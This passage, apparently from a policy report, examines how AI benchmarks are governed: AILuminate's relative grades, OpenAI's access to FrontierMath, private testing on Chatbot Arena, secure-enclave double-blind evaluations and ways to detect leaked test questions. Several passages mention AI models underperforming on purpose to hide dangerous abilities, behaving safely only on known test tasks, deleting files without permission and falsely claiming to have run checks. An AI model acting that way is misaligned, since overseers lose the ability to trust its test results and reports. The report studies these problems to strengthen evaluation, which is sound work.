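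There are good reasons to grade a model against other models. A violation rate depends on how hard the prompts are, so 4% on a difficult test may be better than 1% on an easy one. If MLCommons replaces old prompts with harder ones, a fixed limit of 2% becomes stricter by accident, while a relative grade adjusts. MLCommons also expects small open models to improve, which would raise the standard over time, but nothing in the rule guarantees that they will.

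Ghosh and colleagues say MLCommons's grade should help people without technical knowledge decide whether to buy a system or allow its use. A relative grade can help a hospital choose between two chatbots, but it doesn't show whether either is safe enough for patients. Printing the violation rate and the reference rate beside the grade would help, as would a fixed upper limit for the worst hazards. AILuminate already has one fixed limit, since "Excellent" requires a violation rate of 0.1% or less, which is at most 12 unsafe answers in 12,000. No model could come close to that when the test came out.

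### Which products got grades, and who enforces the rules

For the first results, MLCommons chose Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI because the public was most interested in them. It added Mistral for French, although the French version was late, and let sponsors have their systems tested. It also included OLMo, an older model from a nonprofit that had put less work into safety, to show how hard the test was. The best-known developers therefore couldn't stay out of the results by refusing to pay, but a less famous company could get in by becoming a sponsor. Sponsors that expected a bad grade could decline to be tested, so the sponsors' results are less informative about sponsors in general.

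MLCommons also compared different kinds of product. It tested some systems on the developers' own servers, where the developers could add safeguards, and others as downloadable models, sometimes without the filters their makers recommend. Adding a filter raised Mistral Large's grade from "Fair" to "Good".

AILuminate's rules for developers address some of the problems seen in cladding and car tests. A company can't advertise a grade for a system whose instructions, weights or safety features differ from those of the tested version. It must give the benchmark's version number and mark old results as obsolete. MLCommons discourages tricks that raise a score without making the system safer, such as training a chatbot to refuse to discuss the 12 hazards at all. It periodically retests products and can publicly correct the record or permanently ban a developer.

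Enforcement relies partly on developers' own declarations, and MLCommons might have to ban a company that sponsors it. The paper's appendix also contains a checklist of more than 50 ways the benchmark could fail and the precautions against each. "Peter and Kurt", presumably Mattson and Kurt Bollacker of MLCommons, vouch for the answers. If so, a Google employee vouched for the safeguards of a test that graded Google's models. His answers may all be right, and in some he admits that MLCommons had not adopted a precaution. Still, MLCommons could easily have had someone with no tested product vouch for the answers too.

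### Why companies take part, and what critics say

Ghosh and colleagues, including Google's Mattson, defend industry participation mainly on practical grounds. They argue that a consortium has more money and staff than a university group and can keep a benchmark going for years. They also argue that a list of hazards is useful only if companies, academics and civil society accept it, and that working on it together makes them more likely to accept it.

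The second argument has a weakness, because developers may most easily agree on a list of hazards that none of them finds difficult. MLCommons describes its physical and nonphysical hazards as a minimum for models everywhere and expects some companies to be stricter. Competitors can reasonably agree on a minimum, but a "Good" rating suggests that a product does more than meet one.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) says that claims about AI safety "still rely entirely on company-produced evaluations or company-selected vendors". "Entirely" is too strong, because MLCommons, rather than the tested companies, chose AILuminate's question writers, and it tested the four most prominent developers without waiting for them to sponsor the work. The criticism fits better where tested companies take part in decisions on which all developers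 want the same outcome, such as leaving out expert attackers or counting a disclaimer as enough.

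## AI benchmarks that developers paid for or tried in private

AILuminate has several sponsors, and MLCommons keeps its official questions from all of them. OpenAI, by contrast, paid for and owned the problems in FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics, and could read most of the answers. Meta tried 27 unnamed versions of its models before one launch on Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks chatbots by public vote. FrontierMath and Chatbot Arena measure mathematical ability and popularity, not safety, but the disputes over them revealed details that companies and test makers usually keep private.

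### Who knew about OpenAI's role in FrontierMath

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, announced the maths benchmark FrontierMath in November 2024. Mathematicians wrote its problems, which typically take a specialist several hours to solve. On 20 December OpenAI said its new o3 model had solved more than 25% of them, while most rivals solved around 2%, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's o3*. Nobody had publicly mentioned until that day that OpenAI was paying for the benchmark. The first four versions of the FrontierMath paper left this out, according to *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a January 2025 post on the forum LessWrong.

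Epoch AI then published the terms in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It could see all the problems and their solutions, except the solutions to a holdout set of 50. Epoch could test any company's model and publish the result, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the questions to anyone else. OpenAI could therefore study the test in a way that its rivals couldn't.

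The contract also required Epoch to get OpenAI's permission before naming it as the sponsor. Epoch asked before the November announcement and received permission in time for the o3 announcement. Epoch then announced the partnership but did not explain who owned the problems or who could read them.

The contract didn't stop Epoch from telling the mathematicians that an AI company was paying for their work, but many of them didn't know. The mathematicians' confidentiality agreements covered only the problems, and most believed that only Epoch would use their work, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. Some might have asked for different terms or declined if they had known.

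Epoch promised to tell future contributors about funding and data access before they start, and to make that information public. Its FrontierMath page now links to a conflict-of-interest statement and discloses that OpenAI funded the benchmark and still has exclusive access to part of it.

### Access without evidence of misuse

Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, wrote that OpenAI's access to the problems had "allowed them to evaluate o3 in-house" and that Epoch hadn't yet verified the 25% score. The economist Paul Romer quotes the comment in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*.

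There is no comparable evidence that OpenAI trained o3 on the problems. In a reply to *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch's Tamay Besiroglu said the two organisations had a verbal agreement not to train on them. OpenAI denied training on the problems or using them to guide the development of o3. A developer that has the answers could also gain in less obvious ways, for example by comparing several versions of a model on the problems and releasing the one that does best. OpenAI's denial seems to cover that too, but outsiders can't verify the denial.

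In April 2025 Epoch published its own result for o3, which was lower than the one OpenAI had announced. The gap is weak evidence of cheating, because if o3 had memorised the answers, it would have done well in Epoch's test too, at least on the same problems. A different version of the model, more computing time or a different selection of problems would explain the gap better.

The holdout set allows a more direct check. A model that had trained on the solutions should do better on problems whose solutions OpenAI had than on equally hard problems whose solutions OpenAI didn't have. But Epoch was still finalising the set when it published the terms, so it couldn't yet use the set to verify the December score. With only 50 problems in the set, the comparison would also reveal only a large advantage, because a model that can solve 25% of such problems could easily score anywhere from 13% to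 37%.

Keeping questions private also makes errors harder to catch. In June 2026, Epoch released an update that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Outsiders had little chance of finding them earlier because Epoch has published only 12 problems.

### Picking the best of many versions

A visitor to Chatbot Arena types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores. On the usual scale, a model with a 100-point lead over another should win about 64% of their contests, and one with a 17-point lead should win about 52%.

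Developers can also enter unreleased models anonymously. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, studied about 2 million contests involving 243 models from 42 developers. They found that companies could test several versions in private and publish only the score of the one they chose. For January to March 2025, they counted 27 private versions from Meta, 10 from Google, one from the startup Reka and none from universities. Meta's total rose to 43 when they included the site's separate leaderboard for models that read images.

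A company that tries several versions of a model in private can gain points by picking the luckiest one. If it enters ten equally good versions, their scores will still differ because each one gets different questions and voters. The standard deviation measures how far a score typically lands from its true value. Each version has about a 93.3% chance of scoring less than 1.5 standard deviations too high. The chance that all ten do so is 0.933^10, or about 50%, so about half the time the highest score is at least 1.5 standard deviations too high.

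The average excess is

∫ x · 10 · φ(x) · Φ(x)⁹ dx ≈ 1.54 standard deviations

Here φ(x) is the height of the bell curve at x, and Φ(x) is the share of scores below x. The formula adds up every possible top score, weighted by the chance that one version gets it and the other nine score lower. If the standard deviation is 10 points, the company gains about 15 points on average without improving the model.

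| Equally good versions tried | Average excess, in standard deviations | Excess if the standard deviation is 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 15 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 20 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 22 |

A standard deviation of about 10 points is realistic. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of Cohere's model Aya-Vision-8B without telling the site's operators. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points either way, or about two standard deviations.

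The operators, then called LMArena, disputed much of the study in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. They pointed out that the two copies' margins of error overlapped, so the difference between their scores was ordinary noise. That is correct, but a company exploits such noise when it publishes only its best score.

The two sides also disagreed about the size of the gain. Singh and colleagues estimated about 100 points for ten versions in one passage and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. LMArena said that the study's simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores, and estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 versions and 3,000 votes. By the formula above, these three estimates imply standard deviations of about 65, 27 and 5 points. The experiment with identical copies suggests that noise alone would produce gains closer to LMArena's estimate than to 100 points.

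Larger gains are possible if the versions really differ. When Singh and colleagues entered two versions of a bigger Cohere model, the versions scored 1097 and 1059, with nine other models between them. LMArena argued that it is good to help companies find their best model, which is true if the company releases that model and new voters confirm the score. If a version's private score was 15 points too high after 3,000 votes, adding another 3,000 votes to the count would cut the excess to about 7.5 points. Counting only the new votes would remove it.

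Companies that enter more models also see more of the public's questions. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of Chatbot Arena's data, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received 30%. In an experiment, they raised the share of Chatbot Arena data in a model's training mixture from zero to 70%, and its win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed set of questions taken from the site, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses an AI judge. The experiment shows that training on Arena questions helps with similar questions, but it doesn't measure how much any company gained on the public ranking.

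Most of the study's authors work at Cohere, which competes on LMArena's site. They disclosed this and said they began investigating after one of Cohere's models seemed to appear too rarely. LMArena replied that any developer could test as many versions as the site had room for, that this policy had been public since March 2024, and that it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in 2025. But in the same reply it promised to "explicitly state" in future that developers could test several versions. The earlier rules probably weren't clear, so some developers, such as universities, may not have known they could do this.

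### Llama 4 and the rules that followed

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick and advertised a high score on Chatbot Arena. The score came from an "experimental chat version" that people couldn't download. That version ranked second and the standard one 32nd, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). The experimental version wrote longer answers, with more formatting and many emoticons, and it dropped to fifth when LMArena adjusted for style.

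Noise in the scores can't explain a fall of 30 places. Meta had tuned one model to please voters and released a different one to the public. Similarly, Arconic had a good fire test result for riveted panels, but Grenfell Tower had cassette panels. Meta's label included the word "Experimental", and the site's rules didn't specifically forbid customised versions, according to Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*. LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", in a statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025).

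Meta's head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, denied that the company had trained on test questions. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, later said that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. LeCun was not a neutral source, since he was leaving to found his own AI company, but his account fits what LMArena had already published. It also fits Al-Dahle's denial, because a company can choose a different model for each test without training any of them on the questions.

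LMArena, now called Arena, has since tightened some of its rules. It first planned to mark a score as provisional only if the developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the "preliminary" tag introduced in September 2025 applies to every model that a company has tested anonymously before release, until enough new votes arrive. Under the April 2026 rules in *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, a company that launches a model early on the site must confirm in writing that it will release the same model. If the company releases a different one, Arena removes the score until it can test the new model.

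Arena didn't adopt the study's two strongest proposals, to publish every private score and to cap the number of private versions, perhaps at three. Companies can still test several versions, see the results in private and withdraw any version they don't like. The new tag removes much of the advantage from lucky scores, but companies that test more versions still learn more about what voters like.

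### What carries over to safety tests

A developer could also pick the best of many versions of a model on a safety test. Suppose each of ten versions gives unsafe answers to 2% of prompts. On a test with 100 prompts, a single version has a 13% chance of giving no unsafe answers, but the chance that at least one of the ten gives none is 76%. With 12,000 prompts, the best of the ten would average about 1.8% unsafe answers, so the developer would gain little. These figures treat the ten results as independent, but results from versions that answer the same questions would probably differ by less.

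Developers can also tune a model to the judges of a safety test, as they can with other benchmarks. Chatbot Arena's voters liked long answers and emoticons, and AILuminate's graders accept medical advice that carries a disclaimer, whether or not the advice is correct. A company could learn either preference from private trials. If it also owned a safety test's questions, as OpenAI owned FrontierMath's, it could train the model on them.

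Developers often have the opposite incentive in tests for dangerous abilities. OpenAI wanted o3 to solve as many mathematics problems as possible, but a developer testing whether its model can help make a pathogen may prefer a low score, because a high one could delay the release. Training on the answers would raise the score, but the developer could lower it by giving the model too little time or too few tools. Keeping the questions hidden does not prevent this.

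Misleading scores are easier to expose on ability tests than on safety tests. Anyone could download Llama 4 and see that it didn't write like the version on the leaderboard, and LMArena published the standard version's rank within days. But users can't safely check whether a model gives working instructions for a weapon.

A company might gain less than it seems by picking flattering sections of a safety test. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) tested 24 leading models in 904 scenarios covering 37 kinds of behaviour, including honesty, manipulation and scheming. It found a general alignment factor, meaning that models that did well on some behaviours tended to do well on others. If that holds up, a good honesty score is some evidence of good behaviour in other areas. But part of the pattern could come from general ability, which Ren and colleagues found to correlate with scores on many safety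 benchmarks.

In October 2026 Arena began measuring something closer to safety with its Alignment Index, which compares 27 models across 90,000 real sessions in which they acted as agents. The index counts failures such as deleting files without permission and claiming to have run checks that never happened. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and xAI's Grok 4.7 were among the highest scorers. Real sessions reflect actual use better than invented prompts do. But if companies can privately try several versions in such sessions, Arena will need to prevent them from choosing the one that scored best by chance here too.

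### Developers' own safety reports

Developers usually publish a major model with a system card, a report that describes the model's abilities, its risks and the tests they ran. The developer's staff write the card, choose most of the tests and decide which version to test, though the card may include findings from outside evaluators. Readers therefore can't tell how many versions or settings the staff tried first unless the staff report it.

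Even when a developer uses a public benchmark, there may be little evidence that it measures what it is meant to measure. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) cites a 2025 review by Bean and colleagues of 445 language model benchmarks. More than half used a contested definition of what they measured or no definition, and nearly half came with no reported evidence or argument that they measured it. The review was not limited to safety benchmarks. Developers' internal tests may be better or worse, but outsiders have much less information for judging them.

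Still, developers sometimes act on unwelcome results. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protection against theft of the model and with filters against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's safety policy required these measures for any model that could significantly help someone with basic technical training make such weapons. Its tests had ruled out this ability in earlier models but couldn't rule it out in Opus 4, so Anthropic applied the measures even though it hadn't shown that the model had the ability.

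Anthropic's decision to use the filters had a drawback, since such filters also block some harmless requests, and the company could easily have called an uncertain result a pass. The decision is good evidence that a company's own tests can restrain it, but weaker evidence that they usually will. Anthropic wrote the threshold and chose the tests, it could still sell the model, and a reputation for caution has commercial value. The public may also never hear about companies that find similar results and do nothing.

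### Does control of benchmarks amount to oppression?

Branford and Kraft see FrontierMath and Llama 4 as symptoms of a wider problem of power. They use the work of the philosopher Iris Marion Young, who described five forms of oppression, and argue that AI benchmarking can involve four of them:

- Exploitation: researchers everywhere work to raise scores, while rich companies are best placed to profit from the improvements.
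- Marginalisation: researchers without much computing power, or who work on less common languages, get little recognition.
- Powerlessness: users and many researchers have to accept scores that they can't check or contest.
- Cultural imperialism: tests that mostly reflect Western views pass for neutral measures of good behaviour.

They attribute most of the harm to well-meaning people following normal practice, not to a conspiracy. They argue that the biggest companies could change that practice but haven't, and they call this an avoidable structural injustice, a term from the philosopher Maeve McKeown.

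OpenAI could read benchmark answers that its competitors couldn't, and Meta privately tested 27 versions while university laboratories tested none. Powerlessness matters most for safety, because a hospital or a parent who sees a grade has no practical way to question it.

But the paper is a conceptual argument with no new data, and some of its claims go further than its cases support. Branford and Kraft write that OpenAI and Epoch agreed to keep their partnership secret until o3's release, but by Epoch's account, the contract gave OpenAI control over disclosure, and Epoch asked to disclose the partnership before the benchmark's launch. Branford and Kraft also say the deal "invalidates the very idea of AI evaluation". Yet Epoch was free to publish results for any model, and it used the same benchmark to report a lower score for o3 than OpenAI had. The secrecy and OpenAI's access to the benchmark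 gave people good reason to distrust the December score, but they didn't make every later result worthless.

The Chatbot Arena dispute also shows that smaller companies have some power. Cohere's researchers used the site's data to challenge its rules, and the operators changed several of them within months. The researchers had less success with the rules that matter most to the largest developers, who can still test many versions and keep the scores private.

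Branford and Kraft want regulators to replace vague calls for benchmarking with repeated local tests for particular uses, and to provide places where the people affected can contest the results. This could work well for a school's chatbot, because teachers know what pupils ask. It would work less well for pathogen tests, since the questions may be dangerous to publish and few people can judge the answers. Local tests would also make models harder to compare, and a developer could favour the tests on which its model did best. Regulators would still have to decide who chooses the tests and whether companies must publish every result.

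## Keeping test questions out of developers' hands

Having an independent party hold the test questions is meant to keep developers from training their models on them, whether deliberately or by accident. It is also meant to stop developers from tuning their models to the questions in other ways, such as by writing a filter for those particular requests.

Accidental leaks of test questions are alone a good reason to worry. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Xu and colleagues that found strong evidence of leaked benchmark data in about half of 31 models. It also cites Schaeffer and colleagues (2026), who found that contamination raises scores more in larger models.

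*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) warns that a developer who knew a test's tasks could train a model to underperform on them, which would hide a dangerous ability, or to behave safely only on those tasks.

### Six ways to handle the questions

| Arrangement | Main cost | Where questions can leak | Whom people must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public set | Very little | Everywhere, since anyone can read them | Every developer |
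| Practice set and hidden set | Twice the writing, and a custodian | Question writers, the custodian's staff, the developer's servers | All of those |
| Questions retired after use | Constant writing, and matching new questions to old ones | The same places, but for a shorter time | The same people |
| Questions written afresh for each test | The most writing, and scores that are hard to compare | Writers, and the developer's servers from the first run | Mostly the writers |
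| Third party runs the model on its own computers | Staff, computers and a developer willing to hand over its model | The third party | The third party, by both sides |
| Sealed computing environment | Legal agreements and code review | Flaws in the software or the chips | The chip makers, the host and whoever checks the certificates |

Hidden test questions are still exposed on the computers that run the model. As Kerner (2026) explains in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*, encryption protects a prompt in storage or crossing a network, but the prompt is in plain text while the model processes it. Evaluators have therefore relied on contracts and on developers' promises to keep no logs. In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Google's Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) say that these safeguards have long kept outside prompts confidential. That may be true, but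 outsiders can't check it, and even an honest company can copy a log into the wrong folder by mistake.

Retiring questions limits how long a leak matters. *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the methodology page of Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, lists 14 "legacy" tests alongside the nine in its main index. But after questions are replaced, a model's violation rate may rise only because the new ones are harder.

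A public agency can act as the third party. In July 2026 NIST (2026) invited organisations to join AITE, a programme in which data owners supply tests and developers submit models. NIST promises developers a comparison with other models on data that nobody has used for training. How well this works will depend on where the models run, because any questions NIST had to send to a developer's servers could leak there, as AILuminate's hidden prompts could.

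Developers rarely hand over their best models, which are expensive to make and easy to copy. Trask and colleagues know of no case in which a developer gave an outside evaluator an unencrypted copy of a leading model to protect a benchmark. Evaluators could instead work on the developer's premises. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, prefer this option but consider it unfeasible for now. They recommend combining technical, physical and legal safeguards.

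*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) describes each side as having one set of information it wants to keep private and another set it needs from the other side. The deadlock arises when what one side needs overlaps with what the other wants to keep private. An evaluator needs to run the model, whose weights the developer keeps private, and the developer's computers need to receive the questions, which the evaluator keeps private.

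### The double-blind pilot

On 27 August 2026 Google DeepMind announced a pilot in which neither side had to reveal its secrets to the other. The pilot included two separate tests of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small, cheap Google model. AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, ran one with prompts from MLCommons. The Singapore AI Safety Institute ran the other with its own prompts about content that is harmful in Singapore. OpenMined, a nonprofit, supplied PySyft, the software that managed the exchange.

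Both tests ran in a secure enclave on Google Cloud. An enclave is a computing environment whose memory the chip encrypts, so that even the computer's owner can't read what is inside. The procedure has seven steps:

1. The developer gathers the model's weights and the code that runs it. The evaluator gathers the questions and the evaluation code.
2. One side starts the enclave and pays for it. That side can switch the enclave off but gets no other privileges.
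3. Each side asks the enclave for a signed fingerprint of the software running in it, and checks that it is the software they agreed on.
4. If the two sides' code has to fit together closely, each can upload a fake version of its model or test for the other to practise on.
5. Each side uploads its real material and its code, with any trade secrets in the code blacked out.
6. Each side reads the other's code and decides whether to approve it. A program checks that the blacked-out parts use only operations from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave.
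7. Once both sides have approved, the enclave runs the test and releases the result to whichever side they agreed should have it.

For AVERI's test of Gemini, MLCommons supplied prompts about weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime from a reserve set that no model had ever processed. AVERI's staff encrypted the prompts, decrypted the answers and judged them. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators never saw Gemini's weights, and Google DeepMind saw neither the prompts nor the answers.

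The fingerprint in step 3 relies on a secret key that the manufacturer builds into each chip. NVIDIA, which made the pilot's graphics chip, says the key in its newer chips is never exposed to software or to the computer that hosts them. As the enclave starts, it calculates a hash for each layer from the firmware up to PySyft. A hash is a short code that changes if anything in the software changes. The chip signs the result, and the manufacturer's certificate shows that the signature came from a genuine chip.

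The signature proves which software is running, but not that the software is harmless. To check that, somebody has to read the source code and rebuild it to see whether the copy has the same fingerprint as the running software.

The technical report, by Trask and colleagues, shows that the procedure works with a real commercial model and a real secret test. It gives no violation rates and doesn't say how many prompts the evaluators used, so readers can't tell from it how safe Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite is. Half of its 30 authors list Google as an affiliation. Its figure for the added computing overhead, under 5%, comes from a 2023 NVIDIA article.

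The biggest drawback is the time it takes people. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) describes a 2024 trial of the same approach with staff from Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute. The trial used GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of a public biology dataset. Agreeing on the test and running it took 28 minutes, even with everyone on one call, and moving the data and computing took only 71 seconds of that. Two years later, legal agreements and code review were still the main bottleneck.

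### How far the seal holds

The person using an enclave has to assume that the cloud company and the chip maker won't collude. In the pilot, the cloud company was Google, which also made the model under test. Trask and colleagues admit three related weaknesses:

- Google couldn't easily run Gemini with open-source parts alone, so AVERI couldn't inspect all the code that handled its prompts. AVERI knew this and accepted it.
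- The source code of the enclave's operating system is public, but outsiders can't rebuild an identical copy because each build uses a private signing key. They have to rely on Google's published fingerprints and on an outside check of how Google builds the system.
- Google's own services signed and verified the enclave's certificate.

AVERI therefore still had to trust Google to some extent. I see no sign that Google read the prompts, and reading them would have taken deliberate effort. The pilot protected much better against accidental exposure, such as prompts left in a forgotten log, than against deliberate cheating.

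Moving the enclave to another company's cloud would remove the most obvious conflict. The 2024 trial ran on Microsoft's cloud, where Microsoft and NVIDIA checked the certificates, and neither company had a model in the test. After such a move, Google would have to trust the enclave to protect Gemini's weights from a competitor, roughly as it asked AVERI to trust the enclave with the prompts.

Users of an enclave have to trust the chip makers, whoever hosts it. *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025), by Hazy Research, a Stanford group that built a private chat system, sums this up as "in Jensen and Lisa We Trust", referring to the heads of NVIDIA and AMD. The group's demonstration also required trust in Microsoft, because it ran on closed-source Microsoft code.

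The software inside an enclave can also have flaws. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes an audit of a similar system that Meta built to summarise private messages. The auditors advise developers to include all critical data in the fingerprint and never to trust data outside it.

HD Moore recently planted fake secrets in prompts to AI providers and watched for anyone who used them. OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many providers, then disconnected three of them. According to Miller's *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (2026), one was apparently Phala, which runs models only in enclaves. The leak may have happened outside Phala's enclaves, but users who relied on the enclaves would have been just as exposed.

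An enclave also can't undo an earlier leak. AILuminate's ordinary hidden prompts have already gone to developers' servers for official grading, so putting them in an enclave now would protect them only from further exposure. Using the reserve set was a sensible precaution because only the people who wrote or stored its prompts could have leaked them, and they were under strict confidentiality rules.

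The model in the enclave must also be the one that customers use. The version of Llama 4 that Meta used for the leaderboard wasn't the one it released, and an enclave would have kept the questions secret from Meta but wouldn't have revealed that the versions differed. The pilot's technical report doesn't describe any step for comparing the weights in the enclave with those behind Google's public service, or for checking that the public service uses the same filters and instructions.

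The same technology could close this gap if the developer published a fingerprint of the tested weights, filters and instructions, and the public service produced a signed certificate with the same fingerprint. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a Microsoft service that already publishes which versions of the model, software and system prompt it has approved. Miller reports that OpenAI is testing private processing of customers' prompts. Miller also reports that auditors can use public logs of certificates to check later what ran on a given day.

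Larger models will be harder to run securely. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite ran on a single graphics chip, while the largest models need many. NVIDIA's newer chips can encrypt data across up to eight linked chips, but the 2024 trial's organisers warned that in bigger clusters, the timing of messages between chips could reveal something about the model.

### Detecting a leak

A custodian can look for a leak by comparing questions that the developer could have seen with questions it couldn't. Suppose chatbot B gives unsafe answers to 2% of 1,000 practice prompts and 5% of 1,000 equally hard hidden ones. That is 20 unsafe answers against 50, or 3.5% of all 2,000. The standard error measures how much the gap between the two rates would typically vary by chance:

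standard error = √(0.035 × 0.965 × (1/1,000 + 1/1,000)) ≈ 0.0082

The gap of 0.03 is about 3.7 standard errors (0.03 ÷ 0.0082). If B had no advantage on the practice prompts, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur about once in 4,000 tests.

With only 100 prompts in each set, the same gap would be about 1.2 standard errors, and a gap that large would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. With AILuminate's 12,000 prompts in each set, a gap of half a percentage point would be about two standard errors.

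The calculation assumes that each prompt is an independent trial. If each set of 1,000 prompts consisted of 100 ideas, each worded ten ways, and B always treated all ten wordings of an idea alike, the set would provide no more evidence than 100 prompts. A custodian should therefore count ideas as well as prompts.

Even a large gap doesn't prove cheating. Several things could cause it:

- The hidden prompts may be harder, or may include more of the hazards that B handles badly. Splitting one pool of prompts at random largely prevents this, but a hidden set written a year later may differ.
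- The AI grader may be more accurate on answers to the practice prompts if its makers developed it with them.
- The developer may have changed B's version, filters or settings between the two tests.
- B's developer may have trained it on the practice prompts, which is one of the uses that a practice set invites. The gap would then mean that B had learned those prompts better than it had learned to avoid the hazards.

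MLCommons itself warns of considerable variance in its results because of the choice of prompts and noise from automatic grading.

To check whether the hidden prompts are harder, a custodian can run both sets on an older model finished before the practice set came out. Suppose the older model fails 6% of the practice prompts and 6.5% of the hidden ones. That would explain half a point of B's three-point gap. But the older model's rates are uncertain too, so the remaining 2.5 points would be only about 1.8 standard errors. The custodian would need more prompts, or several older models, before accusing anyone.

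Comparing results on practice and hidden prompts can't reveal a leak of the hidden set. If B's developer had trained it on both sets, B might fail 2% of each. To detect a leak, the custodian needs questions that no model has processed, like those in the MLCommons reserve set. FrontierMath's small holdout set serves a similar purpose. The custodian can use each reserve question this way only once unless the test runs in an enclave, because otherwise the question passes through the developer's servers.

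Moore's trick with fake secrets could help here too. A custodian could put an invented phrase in a few hidden prompts and later ask new models to complete it. A model that completed it would almost certainly have seen the prompts in training, but a failure would prove little, because models don't remember everything they train on.

### The case against secret questions

Outsiders can't check questions they can't read. A secret test may include clearly harmless prompts, or mark good answers as unsafe, without the public or the tested company knowing. Secrecy also made FrontierMath's errors harder to catch. A developer that gets a bad grade can fairly complain if it can't find out why it failed.

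The custodian could publish a random sample of the questions. If 5% of all the questions are faulty, a sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one faulty question (1 − 0.95^60). Somebody other than the custodian should draw the sample, since the custodian would be tempted to choose its best questions. The published questions could no longer be used as secret ones, but 60 out of 12,000 is a small loss.

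The custodian could instead publish the whole test set after retiring it. Anyone could then check old grades, though a company whose product had failed unfairly might already have lost customers. If the custodian publishes a digital fingerprint of the set before testing begins, readers can later confirm that the released questions are the ones it used. Delayed release wouldn't work for questions that could help someone make a pathogen, because they may be just as dangerous in five years.

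For those questions, independent reviewers could read the whole set under a confidentiality agreement and publish their opinion of it. They could also check the answers a developer disputes. This requires trusting the reviewers instead of the custodian, and few people may have both the expertise to judge a pathogen test and no ties to a developer.

Only the questions and the answer key need to be secret. AILuminate's list of hazards and its grading bands are public, and knowing them doesn't let a developer memorise the hidden prompts. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's innovation department (ISED), recommends giving readers enough information to understand, trust and responsibly use a result. For a secret test, that should include the number of questions, who wrote them, how the evaluator graded the answers and the margin of error. The double-blind pilot's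 technical report omits some of these details, which is understandable for a technical demonstration but wouldn't be for a safety grade.

Governments sometimes keep the rules for testing AI models secret too. In November 2026 the Trump administration refused to release key documents about its voluntary testing framework, despite a September agreement with the nonprofit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The need to prevent contamination can't justify withholding the rules on who tests a model and what happens if it fails, though some of the documents may contain sensitive details.

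### What custody cannot repair

Keeping a test's questions secret won't remove the tested companies' influence if they helped decide what it covers. In AVERI's part of the pilot, Google couldn't see any of the prompts. But the prompts came from AILuminate, and working groups that included Google engineers had developed its hazards and definitions of a bad answer. MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* also lists Amazon, Anthropic and AVERI itself among the organisations whose people have collaborated in the group.

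If the maker of chatbot A persuaded such a group to drop self-harm from the test, A would look safer than it is even if an enclave kept the remaining questions completely secret. A developer could also train its chatbot to add disclaimers to medical advice without seeing AILuminate's hidden prompts.

Keeping the questions from developers doesn't prevent a lenient pass mark either. It may even make a pass more persuasive than it should be, because a buyer who hears that the developer never saw the questions may not ask who set the pass mark.

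In the Singapore test, a government institute supplied the prompts, so Google had much less opportunity to influence what the test covered. Other governments could do the same for the hazards they care about most. Tests that developers help write need rules about who may vote on the hazards and the pass mark.

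## Disclosure, recusal and limits on voting

Committees in other fields have long had to deal with members who have a stake in the outcome. Their rules rely on disclosure, recusal (stepping aside from a decision in which one has a private interest) and seats that let a company speak but not vote.

### Rules in other fields

The European Commission's *Horizontal rules on the creation and operation of Commission expert groups* (2016) require people who advise the Commission as independent individuals to declare their interests on a public form. If officials find a conflict, they can reject the person, exclude them from drafting or certain votes, or openly appoint them as the representative of an interest. Companies, unions and charities that become members don't fill in the form, because everyone can see whose interest they represent, but they must join the EU's register of lobbyists.

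The groups must publish their membership, agendas and "meaningful and complete" minutes, with exceptions for matters such as commercial secrets. Members who lose a vote can attach their reasons to the group's opinion. Observers may speak, but they can't vote or help write recommendations.

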